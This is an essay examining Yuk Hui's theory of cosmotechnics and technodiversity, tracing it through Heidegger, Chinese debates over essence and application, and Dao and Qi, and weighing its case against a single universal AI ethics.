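# Cosmotechnics, technodiversity and the case against a universal AI ethics

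## The dispute over one technology and one AI ethics

Governments and companies often write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) on behalf of everyone. In 2021 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation whose stated aim is to make AI work for the good of humanity. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in its 2018 charter that its mission was to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. Anyone who writes such rules relies on some idea of what technology is for and what a good life is. Philosophers disagree about whose ideas these are and whether it matters that they come from a particular place.

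Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong who teaches in Rotterdam, holds that cultures differ in their technologies as well as in their morals, because each joins making, morality and the order of the cosmos in its own way. He calls such a joining a *cosmotechnics*. On his account, modern technology grew out of one region's cosmotechnics. He thinks that if the whole world develops AI along a single path towards superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks), everyone else takes on that region's assumptions too. His opponents defend a universal AI ethics, meaning one set of norms that holds everywhere or that every country should adopt.

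Hui built his position out of two older debates, one German and one Chinese, and he uses three terms to connect them. In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), he uses "technics" for all human making and skilled practice, and "techne" for the ancient Greek understanding of it. He reserves "technology" for what making became in modern Europe, where it tends towards increasing automation.

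### Heidegger's critique of modern technology

In his 1953 lecture *The Question Concerning Technology*, the German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) accepts the ordinary view that technology is a means to an end. A hydroelectric plant is a means, just as a sawmill in the Black Forest is. But he thinks this view is incomplete, because every kind of technics also involves a way things show up for the people who practise it. He calls this "revealing", and he thinks people are most blind to it when they regard technology as neutral.

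In Greek techne, revealing takes the form of *bringing forth*. A silversmith making a chalice considers the silver, the shape and the rite the chalice will serve, and from these helps something new to appear. Heidegger also calls the opening of a blossom bringing forth. He sees craft and growth as closely related, even though a blossom opens on its own and a chalice needs a craftsman.

Heidegger argues that modern technology works differently from older technology. His main example is a power plant on the Rhine. Engineers dam the river so that water pressure turns turbines, which drive generators, and a network of cables carries the current wherever someone wants it. An old wooden bridge had joined the two banks for hundreds of years without changing what the river was. In his view, the plant turns the river into a supplier of water power, because that is what the plant needs. If someone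 objects that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, he answers that it is one only as a sight available on demand to tour groups.

Heidegger calls things in this condition *standing-reserve*, meaning stock that waits for further use. He calls the attitude behind it *enframing* (in German, *Gestell*), in which everything appears as a resource to be measured and used. Closing the plant would not end enframing, because it is an attitude rather than a machine. It extends to people as well, which is why Heidegger remarks on the phrase "human resources". His greatest fear is that enframing crowds out every other way of seeing, until nobody notices that it is one way among several.

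Heidegger's example supports less than he wants it to. Medieval millers also dammed streams and held the water in ponds until they needed it, so storing nature's energy cannot by itself distinguish modern technology from older technology. His better claim is about how much of the world people treat as a resource. The miller treated one stream as a supply of power, but most things in his world were still something else. In the modern world Heidegger describes, the soil, the forest, the river and the forester all appear as resources.

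### Why other technics dropped out of the story

Heidegger describes two stages of technology, Greek techne and modern technology, both European. He regards enframing as the outcome of Western metaphysics, the West's long effort to say what it is for anything to exist. His account leaves out Chinese, Indian and Polynesian ways of making things. Hui (2017), in *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, objects that Heidegger writes as if only a single, homogeneous, planetary technology came after the Greeks.

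Heidegger's private writing suggests that the omission was deliberate. In notebooks from the 1940s, which Hui quotes, he called the sciences and technology necessarily "international", while real thinking had to stay rooted in a particular home and people. On this view, technology can spread anywhere unchanged. He also guessed that if communists came to rule China, the country would become "free" for technology. Hui takes this to mean that China would lose the ability to reflect on technology and change it.

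Heidegger did not expect help from outside Europe either. In a 1966 interview, he told Der Spiegel that any reversal of the modern technological world could come only from the place where that world began. He ruled out adopting Zen Buddhism or other Eastern experiences of the world.

Heidegger's focus on Europe is defensible as history. He set out to explain modern technology, which did take shape in Europe, and an account of its origin need not cover Chinese bronze casting. His focus is harder to defend when he turns to a remedy. If enframing has spread everywhere, people in Kyoto or Lagos have to live with it too, and Heidegger gives them no good reason to look for a remedy only in Greek and German texts.

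Asian readers mostly did not challenge Heidegger on this. The Kyoto School, a group of Japanese philosophers who drew on both Buddhist and German thought, took up his critique enthusiastically. Others matched his idea of *Gelassenheit*, or letting-be, with the Daoist ideal of *wu wei*, or non-action. Hui thinks this reception did harm because readers who used Heidegger to affirm "Eastern" values against Western machines tacitly accepted that there is only one kind of technics, with the same function in every culture.

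### Chinese learning, Western machines

China's own debate about technology began with military defeat. Britain defeated the Qing dynasty in the First Opium War, which ended in 1842, and Britain and France defeated it in the second, which ended in 1860. The Qing had to open the country to foreign powers on their terms. Many Chinese officials blamed the defeats on inferior weapons and ships, and from the 1860s reformers set out to acquire better ones. A slogan of this "self-strengthening" movement, in Columbia University's translation, was "Learn the superior technology of the barbarian, in order to control him."

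The reformers also wanted to remain Confucian. The scholar Feng Guifen had outlined a way to do both in 1861, and the official Zhang Zhidong made it famous in 1898 with the formula "Chinese learning for essence, Western learning for application". (Translators also use "substance" or "foundation" for the Chinese *ti*, and "function" for *yong*.) Under this formula, foreign techniques were welcome as long as they served a moral and political order that stayed Chinese. The Guangxu emperor had Zhang's book sent to all officials and students.

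Zhang had urged readers to study foreign technologies, and he thought China could adopt foreign arsenals without adopting a parliament for the time being. In *Zhang Zhidong on the Central Government, 1898*, he rejects a republic as a source of "a hundred evils", dismisses personal liberty as a mistranslation, and wants China to resist foreign nations through loyalty to the emperor.

Historians usually read the formula as a doctrine of cultural conservatism, and as Kwong noted in *The T'i—Yung Dichotomy and the Search for Talent in Late-Ch'ing China* (2008), it has long had critics. One of the sharpest, the translator Yan Fu, argued in 1902 that Chinese and Western learning each have their own essence and application, so nobody can take the essence from one and the application from the other without ruining both.

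Hui agrees. He considers the reformers "Cartesian", after Descartes, who divided mind from body, because they believed that Chinese thought, the mind, could stay intact while the country replaced its instruments, the body. In his view, the new instruments changed the thought. Modern technology became the basis of Chinese life, and the older categories no longer fitted what people were doing.

The history may not support Hui. China lost a war to Japan in 1895 despite three decades of self-strengthening, but the formula may not be to blame. Columbia University attributes the slow pace of reform to a lack of government support, which is a more ordinary explanation. Japan's modernisers also had a similar slogan, "Japanese spirit, Western techniques", and Japan won. Hui could answer that victory is the wrong test, because his claim is about whether a way of thinking survives the import of machines,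 and a country's way of thinking can disappear even if its army wins. That is fair, but it also means that the battles of the 1890s cannot count as evidence for him.

A later version of the formula appears in AI policy. A government that takes a foreign AI model and adjusts its answers to local values assumes, as Zhang did, that the tool can be separated from the values.

### Needham's question

There was also a historical question behind the military one. For many centuries China had been ahead of Europe in much of science and engineering. According to The New Atlantis' *In Search of Chinese Science*, the British biochemist Joseph Needham proposed a book on the subject to Cambridge University Press in May 1948 because he wanted to know what in Chinese civilisation had prevented modern science from arising there. The book became the series *Science and Civilisation in China*, which has run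 to more than two dozen volumes. In the classic wording quoted in Sivin (1982), *Why the Scientific Revolution Did Not Take Place in China*, Needham asked why modern science, with its mathematical hypotheses about nature and its uses in advanced technology, rose only in the West and only in Galileo's time.

Needham himself believed that science is essentially universal. In *Varieties of Technological Experience*, a 2018 review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the philosopher Carl Mitcham says Needham looked for hidden continuities between Chinese and European discovery, and attributed China's lost lead to contingent conditions of geography, politics, economics and religion. On this view, science develops along a single path, and those conditions slowed China's progress.

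The historian Nathan Sivin thought the question was a mistake. He argued that historical research cannot explain why something did not happen in China, and that people ask because they already hold mistaken assumptions about what had to happen. He added that, by the criteria historians of science use, China did have a scientific revolution in the eighteenth century, but without the social consequences people expect of one.

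Hui asks the same question but looks to metaphysics for the answer. He draws on the Confucian philosopher Mou Zongsan (1909–1995), who held that Chinese thinkers cared less about analysing appearances than about what lies beyond them. Hui argues that people with those priorities developed a different technics, and he does not treat modern science as a goal they failed to reach. Sivin's work partly supports him, because it undermines the idea of a single path of development. But Sivin's first objection also applies to Hui. If China's economy cannot explain why something did not happen, it is hard to see why its metaphysics could.

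### Yuk Hui

Hui studied computer engineering at the University of Hong Kong, then wrote his doctorate at Goldsmiths in London under Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020), a French philosopher who argued that human memory and the sense of time depend on tools. He is now Professor of Philosophy at Erasmus University Rotterdam, where he directs an institute for philosophy and technology.

His first two books appeared in 2016. *On the Existence of Digital Objects* grew out of his doctorate and asks what kind of thing a digital object is. *The Question Concerning Technology in China* answers Heidegger's lecture, as the title suggests, and introduces cosmotechnics. *Recursivity and Contingency* followed in 2019, *Art and Cosmotechnics* in 2021, and both *Post-Europe* and *Machine and Sovereignty* in 2024. *Kant Machine* (2026) turns to AI directly. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's announcement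 of the book, its questions include whether machines can be moral and whether there could be an algorithm for perpetual peace.

Hui does not champion China against the West. In *Philosophy of Technology in China*, a 2017 interview with the Institute of Network Cultures, he put China on the same technological timeline as the West but said that Chinese thought lagged behind. He also rejects any return to a pure tradition. He wants people to take over modern technology and redirect it, and he explicitly sets himself apart from traditionalists who would refuse it.

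### Three meanings of "universal"

Hui and his opponents argue about whether norms for AI are universal, but they can easily misunderstand each other because "universal" covers three separate claims.

A norm may be *true for everyone*, meaning it holds whether or not anyone believes it. Steel melts at the same temperature in Sheffield and Wuhan, and many philosophers think torture is likewise wrong everywhere.

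An AI ethics may be universal in the sense that *everyone accepts it*, which one can check by asking people or counting signatures. UNESCO's member states adopted its AI recommendation without a dissenting vote. This comes close to universal acceptance among governments, but it is little evidence of what their citizens think.

Or it may be *imposed on everyone*, through force, trade or dependence on somebody else's machines. Hui describes globalisation this way, as a largely one-sided process in which economic and technical power turned one region's worldview into a global metaphysics.

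Being true everywhere, being imposed everywhere and being accepted everywhere are different kinds of universality, and evidence for one is poor evidence for another. In the Opium Wars, the ballistics of British naval guns held for both sides, and Britain imposed the treaties that followed. Chinese reformers then accepted the guns but rejected the politics of their makers. Similarly, if Hui shows that colonial power spread a norm, he has not shown that the norm is false. Two hundred signatures would not make it true either, and a stronger party can still wrong people by forcing a true norm on them.

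Three positions divide the field. Hui wants *technodiversity*, the deliberate cultivation of several technologies with different aims and ways of knowing, so he opposes a single global path for AI. Defenders of universal AI norms reply that AI can harm people in much the same ways everywhere, so some rules should bind every developer and state. Ethical pluralists hold that people can share rules for AI while justifying or applying them through different traditions.

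## Yuk Hui's argument that every technology carries a cosmology

In *Cosmo, Cosmologia e Cosmotecnica*, an Italian extract from his book on China, Hui (2016) asks whether, if there are many natures, as some anthropologists think, there can also be many technics that differ in more than function and style. He means technics that differ *ontologically*, in what their makers take to exist, and *cosmologically*, in how their makers think the world fits together. Technodiversity in this sense is harder to defend than the undisputed point that people in different places make different things, such as kayaks and gondolas.

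A cosmology in this sense is a people's account of how the world is ordered and where humans belong in it. Hui told Perera and Koh (2024) in *Placing Technology* that this differs from astrophysics because a cosmology also guides how people deal with animals, plants and their surroundings.

### Two claims that seem to contradict each other

Hui starts from an antinomy. Immanuel Kant used this word for a pair of claims that contradict each other even though each seems to have a good argument behind it. In Hui's 2016 version, the two claims are roughly these:

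- *Thesis:* Technics is a human universal. People everywhere extend their bodies and store memory outside themselves, and cultures differ only as far as local circumstances bend this common tendency.
- *Antithesis:* Technics is not a human universal. A culture's cosmology affects its technologies, and they have autonomy only within that cosmological setting.

The thesis is more familiar. A hammer extends the arm, and a tally stick holds a number its owner would otherwise have to remember. Hui finds it almost impossible to deny that technics can work this way. But he also wants to defend the antithesis, which he shortens to the claim that technics is always cosmotechnics.

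A year later, in *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, Hui worded the antithesis more strongly. He wrote that particular cosmologies enable and constrain technology, and that there is therefore no single technology. This is a stronger claim because a belief can affect how people build boats without being what enables them to build boats.

Kant settled some of his antinomies by arguing that both claims are true because they concern different things. Hui eventually gives the same kind of answer, but he first has to show that the thesis is incomplete.

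### The wheel and its spokes

Hui takes most seriously the version of the thesis put forward by André Leroi-Gourhan (1911–1986), a French anthropologist and palaeontologist. Leroi-Gourhan traced technics back to the point in evolution when human hands became free. From then on, people transferred functions of the body and memory to objects, which in turn changed the people who used them.

Hui adopts two terms that Leroi-Gourhan used to explain why tools are alike in some ways and different in others. A *technical tendency* is a line of invention that people anywhere will follow, such as the wheel. A *technical fact* is the form an invention takes in one place, such as whether the wheel has spokes. Leroi-Gourhan regarded the tendency as necessary and the facts as accidental, because facts arise when the tendency meets thousands of coincidences in the surroundings, or *milieu*. In the earliest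 technics the tendency dominates, and people all over the world arrive at similar flints and crude wheels. Local differences become clearer later, and they make the cultures that produced them more distinct.

Hui accepts much of this. In his conversation with Perera and Koh, he credited Leroi-Gourhan with a profound account of how strongly matter shapes the invention of tools. But he objects that Leroi-Gourhan traced the development of individual tools to compare and rank them across cultures, and rarely discussed cosmology or metaphysics. In a passage that Pavanini quotes in *Cosmotechnics from an anthropotechnological perspective*, Hui argues that a general tendency to move memory into objects cannot explain why each culture does so at its own pace and in its own direction. He thinks the pace and direction depend on social, cultural and metaphysical conditions as well as biological and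 geographical ones.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because by Hui's own summary Leroi-Gourhan already counts cultural differences among the causes of technical facts. The two disagree about whether cosmology should count as a separate factor in a milieu, alongside others such as timber, rainfall, taxes and neighbours. To support his view, Hui needs cases where cosmology explains a difference that the other factors do not. Spokes are not a promising case, because a spoked wheel is lighter than a solid one, which helps a charioteer whatever his cosmology.

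### Stolen fire and the divine farmer

Hui looks to stories about where technics came from to find the missing factor. He doubts that any philosopher has fully left myth behind, though philosophers like to think they have. He suspects that European philosophers took part of their idea of technics from the myth of Prometheus.

In Plato's version of the story, Epimetheus hands out skills to all the other living things and has none left for humans, so his brother Prometheus steals fire from the god Hephaestus to make up for the mistake. In Hesiod's version, Prometheus cheats Zeus over a sacrifice, Zeus hides fire from humans, and Prometheus steals it. Zeus punishes him by chaining him to a cliff, where an eagle eats his liver every day and it grows back every night. In Aeschylus, Prometheus is the source of all the crafts, including numbers and writing.

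In the Chinese stories that Hui compares with these, humans owe their skills to the kindness of three sages who led ancient tribes, and nobody has to steal or defy heaven to get them. Nüwa makes human beings out of clay and mends the broken sky with stones of five colours. Fuxi, her brother and later her husband, invents the eight trigrams, the figures on which the *Book of Changes* is based. Shennong, whose name means "divine farmer", invents agriculture and medicine, and risks poisoning himself by trying hundreds of plants to find out which are edible.

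Hui connects this with the sinologist Jacques Gernet's view that Greek rationality needed a radical separation between the world of the gods and the world of humans, which never took place in China. If that is right, a Greek could see technics as something humans hold against the gods, but a Chinese reader of the old stories would have had no reason to. Hui therefore objects when modern writers who hope that technology will liberate humanity invoke Prometheus as a universal figure, and warns that this risks a subtle kind of colonialism.

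The contrast between Greek and Chinese myth is less sharp than in Hui's summary. One of his own footnotes mentions a second Prometheus, a god of potters and metalworkers with his own festival, whom scholars distinguish from the Titan that Zeus punished. Chinese myth has divine violence too, since the sky that Nüwa mends broke in a war between the god of fire and the god of water. More basically, a story about the origin of ploughing is evidence of how people regarded ploughing, but not necessarily of how they did it, since two farmers could disagree about whether heaven gave them the plough or begrudged it and still plough in the same way.

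Hui is aware of this and says he wants to do more than point out that myths differ. He later told Perera and Koh that people who treat cosmologies as mere myths turn them into statements of identity. He needs to link the stories to how people make and use things.

### What cosmotechnics means

Hui uses the term "cosmotechnics" for the link between a technology and its cosmology. He defines it as the unification of the cosmos and the moral through technical activities, in which he includes both craft and art.

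Hui illustrates this with an example from the anthropologist Tim Ingold. The Cree of north-eastern Canada say that reindeer are easy to kill because the animals offer themselves to the hunter out of goodwill, or even love. A Cree hunter who shoots a reindeer is using a technique, but he is also acting on a belief about what reindeer are and responding to an offer, which is a moral matter. On Hui's reading, a description of only the weapon and the aim would leave out most of what happened.

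Pavanini thinks a culture gets its picture of the world and its moral code together, through technical activity. He warns against reading the definition to mean that people have both first and then use tools to join them. His view is plausible for a hunter, who learns what a reindeer is, and how to treat one, by hunting. But it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can find a cosmology that existed before any technics and check what difference technics made.

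Hui argues that modern Westerners also have a cosmotechnics, though they rarely notice it. He told the Institute of Network Cultures that the West lost the concept when astrophysics replaced cosmology. But in the book he insists that the West still has a cosmotechnics, which views the cosmos as a stock to exploit and is close to what Heidegger called enframing. For Hui, even an engineer who believes she is simply solving a problem is working inside a cosmology.

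Much of this comes from Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989), a French philosopher of technology who used the terms *figure* and *ground* from the psychology of perception. The figure is what stands out, like a face in a portrait, and the ground is what it stands out against. In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), Simondon imagined an early "magical" phase of human life in which figure and ground were still united. A mountain, a giant rock or an old tree stood out as a place of power but remained part of the landscape. Later, the figures became the concern of technics and the ground became the concern of religion, where people came to imagine it as an unlimited, godlike power. Simondon wanted philosophers to bring the two back together.

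He thought this could happen in a modern setting, and gave the example of a television aerial. The aerial is rigid, but it points towards a distant transmitter on high ground, so the human network and the shape of the land fit each other. In the same terms, Hui thinks the self-strengthening reformers treated Western machines as a figure on a Chinese ground, but the machines became the ground.

Hui's other main source is Philippe Descola, a French anthropologist who sorts cultures by how they compare humans with animals, plants and other nonhumans. The comparison covers *interiority*, meaning an inner life of thoughts and intentions, and *physicality*, meaning bodies and material processes. A culture can regard nonhumans as similar to or different from humans in each respect, which gives four ontologies.

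| Ontology | Interiority | Physicality | What people take for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animism | Similar | Different | An animal has an inner life like a human's in another kind of body |
| Totemism | Similar | Similar | A human group and its totem share inner and bodily qualities |
| Naturalism | Different | Similar | All bodies obey the same physics, but only humans have minds and culture |
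| Analogism | Different | Different | All beings differ, so people look for correspondences that link them |

The modern West is naturalist in this scheme, but Descola found that analogism was dominant in Europe during the Renaissance and that naturalism triumphed only in the seventeenth century. This helps Hui, because it makes the modern Western view look like one option among four, and a recent one. But it should also make him cautious, because if Europeans could change their ontology that quickly, a civilisation's cosmology is not permanent, and nobody can simply infer a people's technics from its oldest traditions.

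In *On Cosmotechnics*, Hui (2017) presents cosmotechnics as the common denominator of Descola, who tries to get past the opposition between nature and culture, and Simondon, who tries to do the same for culture and technics. Hui thinks Descola hides technology by speaking vaguely of "practice". In *Sobre cosmotécnica*, the Portuguese translation of the same article, Hui argues that an ontology is possible only when it is already complicit with technical life, meaning the invention, production and everyday use of things. A change in technical life therefore directly changes the ontology, so he doubts that people can simply restore an indigenous ontology once modern machines have arrived.

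In that argument, tools shape cosmology. But Pavanini points out that Hui sometimes describes the reverse, as when he suggests that China's technology developed as it did partly because Chinese culture did not elaborate on time and geometry. Pavanini's solution is that technics and a culture's view of the world shape each other.

Hui's argument requires that tools and cosmologies shape each other. If tools did not shape cosmologies, importing machines would not have harmed Chinese thought, and if cosmologies did not shape tools, reviving Chinese thought would not change the machines. But mutual influence does not establish which influence is stronger. In Hui's own account of modern history, it has mostly been that of the machines.

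### Dao and Qi

Hui uses China as his test case. Modern Chinese has two possible words for technics, *jishu* and *keji*, but translators coined both to render Western terms. Hui refuses to start from either word because he thinks they create the illusion that the Western idea always had a Chinese counterpart.

"Metaphysics" raises the same problem. Its usual Chinese translation is *xing er shang xue*, the study of what is above forms, which is Dao. Heidegger held that modern technology marks the end of metaphysics. In e-flux's *The Call of the Unknown in Art and Cosmotechnics*, Hui notes that in Chinese this would seem to mean that modern technology is the end of Dao, and he thinks anyone can see that something is wrong.

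So Hui works with two old Chinese terms instead. *Dao* (道) is the way or order that runs through all things and that no particular thing fully embodies. *Qi* (器) is a tool, vessel or utensil. (A different word, 氣, meaning breath or energy, is also romanised as "qi", so this report writes it as "ch'i".) An ancient commentary on the *Book of Changes* places Dao above forms and Qi below them. A cup takes up space and can be pointed at, unlike Dao. Hui holds that the relation between Dao and Qi characterises Chinese thinking about technics.

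He explains their connection through *ganying*, literally "feeling" and "response", which he follows Needham in translating as *resonance*. The idea rests on a unity between human beings and Heaven, the cosmic order that grounds morality. Because everything belongs to one whole, a change in one part calls for a response in another. A ruler should therefore avoid executing criminals in the spring, since the change of seasons expressed the will of Heaven. On Hui's account, people feel such a duty because they belong to the same whole as the seasons, and it does not originate in private conscience.

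Ritual vessels, or *li qi*, illustrate the role of tools in Hui's argument. The Confucian *Book of Rites* has a long section on them, which according to Hui teaches that people can maintain morality only by using these vessels properly. For the Confucians he describes, a bronze cup used at a ceremony helped to keep humans and Heaven in their right relation, though a visitor from another tradition might see it as a prop. This example fits his definition best because it plainly includes the cosmic order, the moral order and the object.

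Hui draws philosophical support from Mou Zongsan. Kant distinguished *phenomena*, things as they appear to us, from *noumena*, things as they are in themselves, and denied that humans have the "intellectual intuition" needed to know noumena directly. Mou replied that Chinese philosophers recognised and cultivated this kind of intuition. He thought they had developed a *moral metaphysics*, an account of reality that starts from morality, while Kant had produced only a metaphysical study of morals. Roughly speaking, Hui places Dao among the noumena and Qi among the phenomena.

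Hui disagrees with Mou about technology. Mou wanted to show that Chinese thought could develop modern science from its own resources if the moral mind deliberately limited itself and took up the analysis of appearances. Hui calls this idealist. In his view, Mou relied entirely on a change in the mind and hardly considered the tools, so the second half of Hui's book returns to technical objects.

Hui thinks that the way Chinese thinkers related Qi to Dao changed over time. He traces the change through a series of formulas, beginning in the age of Confucius and Laozi. In the first three, Qi enlightens Dao, Qi carries Dao, and Qi serves Dao, so a tool gets its worth from an order larger than itself. The next formula, Dao serves Qi, reverses the relation and suggests that thought has become a way of getting better tools. Finally, a crude materialism separated the two altogether, and Hui suggests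 that one might call this China's own "end of metaphysics".

He connects these changes with historical crises. In his interview with the Institute of Network Cultures, he tentatively distinguished three *epistemes*, Michel Foucault's word for the background structure that determines what counts as knowledge in a period or culture. The first took shape after the fall of the Zhou dynasty, as Confucians came to justify political and personal conduct by appeal to the heavens. The second came in the eleventh century, when neo-Confucians responded to the spread of Buddhism by rebuilding a cosmology centred on morality. After the Opium Wars, Chinese thinkers searched for another episteme that could cope with Western technology, but failed because they didn't understand that technology well enough. Hui thinks people can deliberately reinvent an episteme, and he wants to resume the search.

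Hui's account of Qi and Dao is mainly a history of what philosophers wrote. If the relation between the two shaped Chinese technics, the move from "carries" to "serves" should have left traces in kilns, looms and ships as well as in commentaries. Hui says he is not writing a detailed history of technologies, which he leaves to Needham and other historians. That division of labour is reasonable, but it means his account cannot by itself show that the philosophy influenced how things were made.

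### The doctor and the butcher

Chinese medicine is one field where philosophy clearly reached the practitioner. Traditional doctors describe the body in the terms cosmologists use for the world, such as yin and yang, harmony, and the five elements of wood, fire, earth, metal and water. Hui told Gardels in *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots* that Western doctors heal by applying science to the body mechanistically, while traditional Chinese doctors try to foster harmony within it so that healing ch'i can flow.

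This is much better evidence for him than the myths. A doctor who finds an imbalance of yin and yang will treat the patient differently from a doctor who finds a bacterium. The cosmology guides the diagnosis and the diagnosis guides the treatment, so a different view of the world produces a different technique.

But Hui himself told Perera and Koh that Chinese intellectuals and sinologists adopted the contrast between an organic East and a mechanistic West only in the early twentieth century, including in the theory of medicine. Some of what now looks like an ancient difference may therefore come from a modern way of describing the two traditions.

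Medicine is also an unusually favourable case, because doctors work on human beings, and every cosmology includes ideas about human beings. Fewer include ideas about machines such as drainage pumps. The example does not show that the treatments work. Hui grants that modern science has found many ancient ways of thinking to be full of misconceptions, and he does not ask anyone to believe them again.

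His other main example is a story from the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic. Duke Wen Huei asks the butcher Pao Ding how he cuts up cattle so well. Pao Ding answers that he loves Dao, which is more splendid than skill. When he began, he saw only the whole animal. After three years he saw it in parts, and now he works by intuition rather than sight. He slides the blade into the gaps between the bones and never touches a tendon. When he reaches a difficult spot, he slows down and feels for the way through. A good butcher changes his knife every year because he cuts through tendons, and a bad one changes it every month because he cuts through bones. Pao Ding has used the same knife for nineteen years, and it looks newly sharpened. After hearing this, the duke says he has learned how to live.

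Hui takes the story to mean that only Dao can perfect technics, so perfecting a tool or a skill is not enough. The knife still matters, because it passes through the empty spaces without wearing out and so, Hui says, fully realises itself as a knife. The duke's reply also matters to Hui, because it shows that the duke has learned how to live from an account of butchery.

The story illustrates very well how understanding can change a practice. Pao Ding's knife has lasted nineteen years, while the man who hacks through bones needs a new one every month. But the story is a poor illustration of differences between cultures. All the butchers in it are Chinese, they presumably share a cosmology, and they use the same kind of knife. The man who hacks through bones lacks Pao Ding's understanding despite growing up among the same beliefs. Greek readers had a similar image in the *Phaedrus*, where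 Plato compares a good thinker to someone who divides a thing at its natural joints and does not break the parts as a bad butcher would.

### From perceiving technics differently to having different technics

Hui's whole argument depends on a step from how cultures perceive technics to what technics are. He concedes that technics everywhere extends the body and stores memory, and adds that skills and artificial products "may not be perceived or reflected upon in the same way in different cultures". Few people would object to that, but it does not follow that there are many technics that differ ontologically, as he goes on to claim. People can classify a thing differently without the thing itself being different, as when sailors classed whales as fish.

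Hui is more careful in some places, where he says that the *philosophical concept* of technics is not universal, and that technics as certain European philosophers define it never existed in China. Read narrowly, this claim is about ideas and is probably right. He makes a good case that neither Qi nor Dao means what the Greeks meant by *techne*.

However, Hui opposes a single technological path, so he needs cosmologies to make a difference to the technology itself, not only to people's ideas about it. If cultures differed only in how they understand technics, the whole world could use one AI system and each culture could interpret it in its own way. Hui would then have no grounds for asking anyone to build another.

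Hui could show this in two ways. One is to argue that cosmology is a *cause* of what people make. The best evidence would come from societies with similar materials, needs, wealth and trade but different cosmologies, whose tools differed in ways that only the cosmologies explained. A society whose tools changed after its cosmology did, while little else changed, would also be good evidence.

Or he could argue that a tool's meaning is part of what the tool is, so that a difference in meaning is a difference in technics. This works well for a ritual vessel, which is just a cup without the ritual, but badly for a cannon, which sinks ships regardless of what the people on either side believe.

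An example from Pavanini shows how far an argument from meaning can go. He describes Australian Aboriginal communities that long used psychoactive substances in structured rituals, which held the group together and connected its generations. After colonisation broke up that way of life, people used drugs, now mostly imported alcohol, to retreat from the collapse around them. In his view, the technical practice stayed much the same while its use changed completely.

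One might object that alcohol is a different substance and that dispossession explains more here than cosmology does. But even if one accepts Pavanini's description, it shows the gap in Hui's argument, because meaning greatly affected people's lives even though the technics, by Pavanini's account, barely changed.

Hui's best answer, in a later passage of the book that Pavanini quotes, is that technical devices are universal *somatically* but not necessarily *cosmologically*. They are somatically universal because they extend the organs of a body that all humans share. But technics also acquires meanings beyond its bodily functions, he says, in so far as cosmological thinking drives and constrains it. This settles the antinomy as Kant settled some of his, because the thesis is true of what tools do for the body and the antithesis is true of their place in a way of life.

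The distinction explains how two peoples can own the same knife and live with it differently, but it gives less reason to think they would make different knives. "Drives" and "constrains" are causal terms, but in that passage Hui qualifies them with "in so far as", which leaves open how far cosmology does either. He also hedges his example about time and geometry, saying only that their absence "may have served" as a condition of China's technological development. Whether it did is a question for historians of technology and can't be answered by analysing the word Dao.

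In later interviews Hui has placed less weight on the past. He told Perera and Koh that his book used China only as an example, to suggest that people can imagine other technologies. He also repeated what he called a very bold claim, that there is "no cosmology as such" and only cosmotechnics, because a cosmology that people merely recite becomes a way to mark identity. He would rather people create technologies that respond to local problems. He calls the result a difference of "worlding", meaning a difference in the world that people build and live in.

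If this is the argument, Hui has to show that people who start from different premises today could build something that would not have come from the dominant technology. He no longer has to prove that ancient China had a technics of its own. The new claim is easier to defend because it is only about what is possible, but the most convincing proof would be a working example.

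## What technodiversity asks of artificial intelligence

Anyone who starts from different premises today has to do so among machines that already exist. In e-flux, Hui recalls a talk at the Centre Pompidou in Paris where the decolonial thinker Walter Mignolo showed a video of an Indigenous man explaining an ancient Latin American cosmology at a blackboard. While the man was drawing, his iPhone rang. Hui asks what the phone has to do with the cosmology, and he thinks there is a problem if the answer is nothing.

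The man's cosmology played no part in deciding what his phone is for or how it works. Under technodiversity, it could. So Hui wants Indigenous or Confucian thought to influence what people build AI to do and what they count as knowledge when they build it, not just to be something a chatbot can discuss well.

The demand for technodiversity in AI needs its own reasons, because proof that Greek and Chinese technics differed two thousand years ago would not show that anyone can build a Chinese kind of AI today. Hui starts by asking what kind of machine AI is.

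### Machines that adapt

Hui told Perera and Koh that critics who call ChatGPT mechanistic are making an "epistemological mistake", because they rely on a contrast between the mechanical and the living that belongs to one period of European history. Many critics of AI draw this contrast when they argue that computers are mechanical, while human beings are alive and think in a way no mechanism can.

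The distinction between the mechanical and the organic, which Yuk Hui takes from Kant, made sense for clocks. Hui compares a clock, which stops if one gear is missing, with a spider that loses two legs, regains its balance and keeps walking. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* reports the comparison in its summary of an interview he gave to Filosofie Magazine in July 2026.

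In 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded *cybernetics*, the study of systems that regulate themselves through feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room and turns the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it measures next. Wiener argued that such machines had overcome the old opposition between mechanism and life, and Hui largely accepts this.

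Hui calls the general pattern *recursivity*. In his interview with Gardels, he described it as a looping movement in which something returns to itself to determine itself, while remaining open to *contingency*, or unplanned events. The factory machines that Marx saw in Manchester repeated the same motion, whereas each cycle of a recursive system takes in something new and affects the next. Hui compares this to the soul, which returns to itself after each new encounter and keeps the traces as memory.

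In *The Thinking Machine*, a response to Hui's latest book, Lee (2026) objects that "recursivity" groups operations that have little in common. When developers train a language model, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. When the finished model writes, it chooses each piece of text based on the text so far, but those numbers typically stay the same. A company, not the model, decides whether users' reactions go into a later round of training. Lee argues that treating all this as one self-transforming process makes AI look more autonomous than it is and hides the data, labour, energy and corporate decisions behind it.

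Lee is right about the machines, and his point is partly useful to Hui. If AI consists of several separate loops, people could build it differently in several places.

Hui's account of cybernetics also rules out correcting Western machines simply by borrowing the more relational and organic way of thinking often credited to the East. Hui points out that Wiener already saw a feedback system in Chinese cosmology, because Heaven could punish an emperor who did wrong. If the resonance between Heaven and humans is only feedback, Western engineers have had it since the 1940s.

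Hui thinks cybernetics leaves out *locality*. Economic planners treat the world as uniform space, but people live in particular places, each with its own geography and sometimes its own sacred sites. Hui told Perera and Koh that cybernetics is still an attempt to offer a universal solution to everything, and that no such solution exists.

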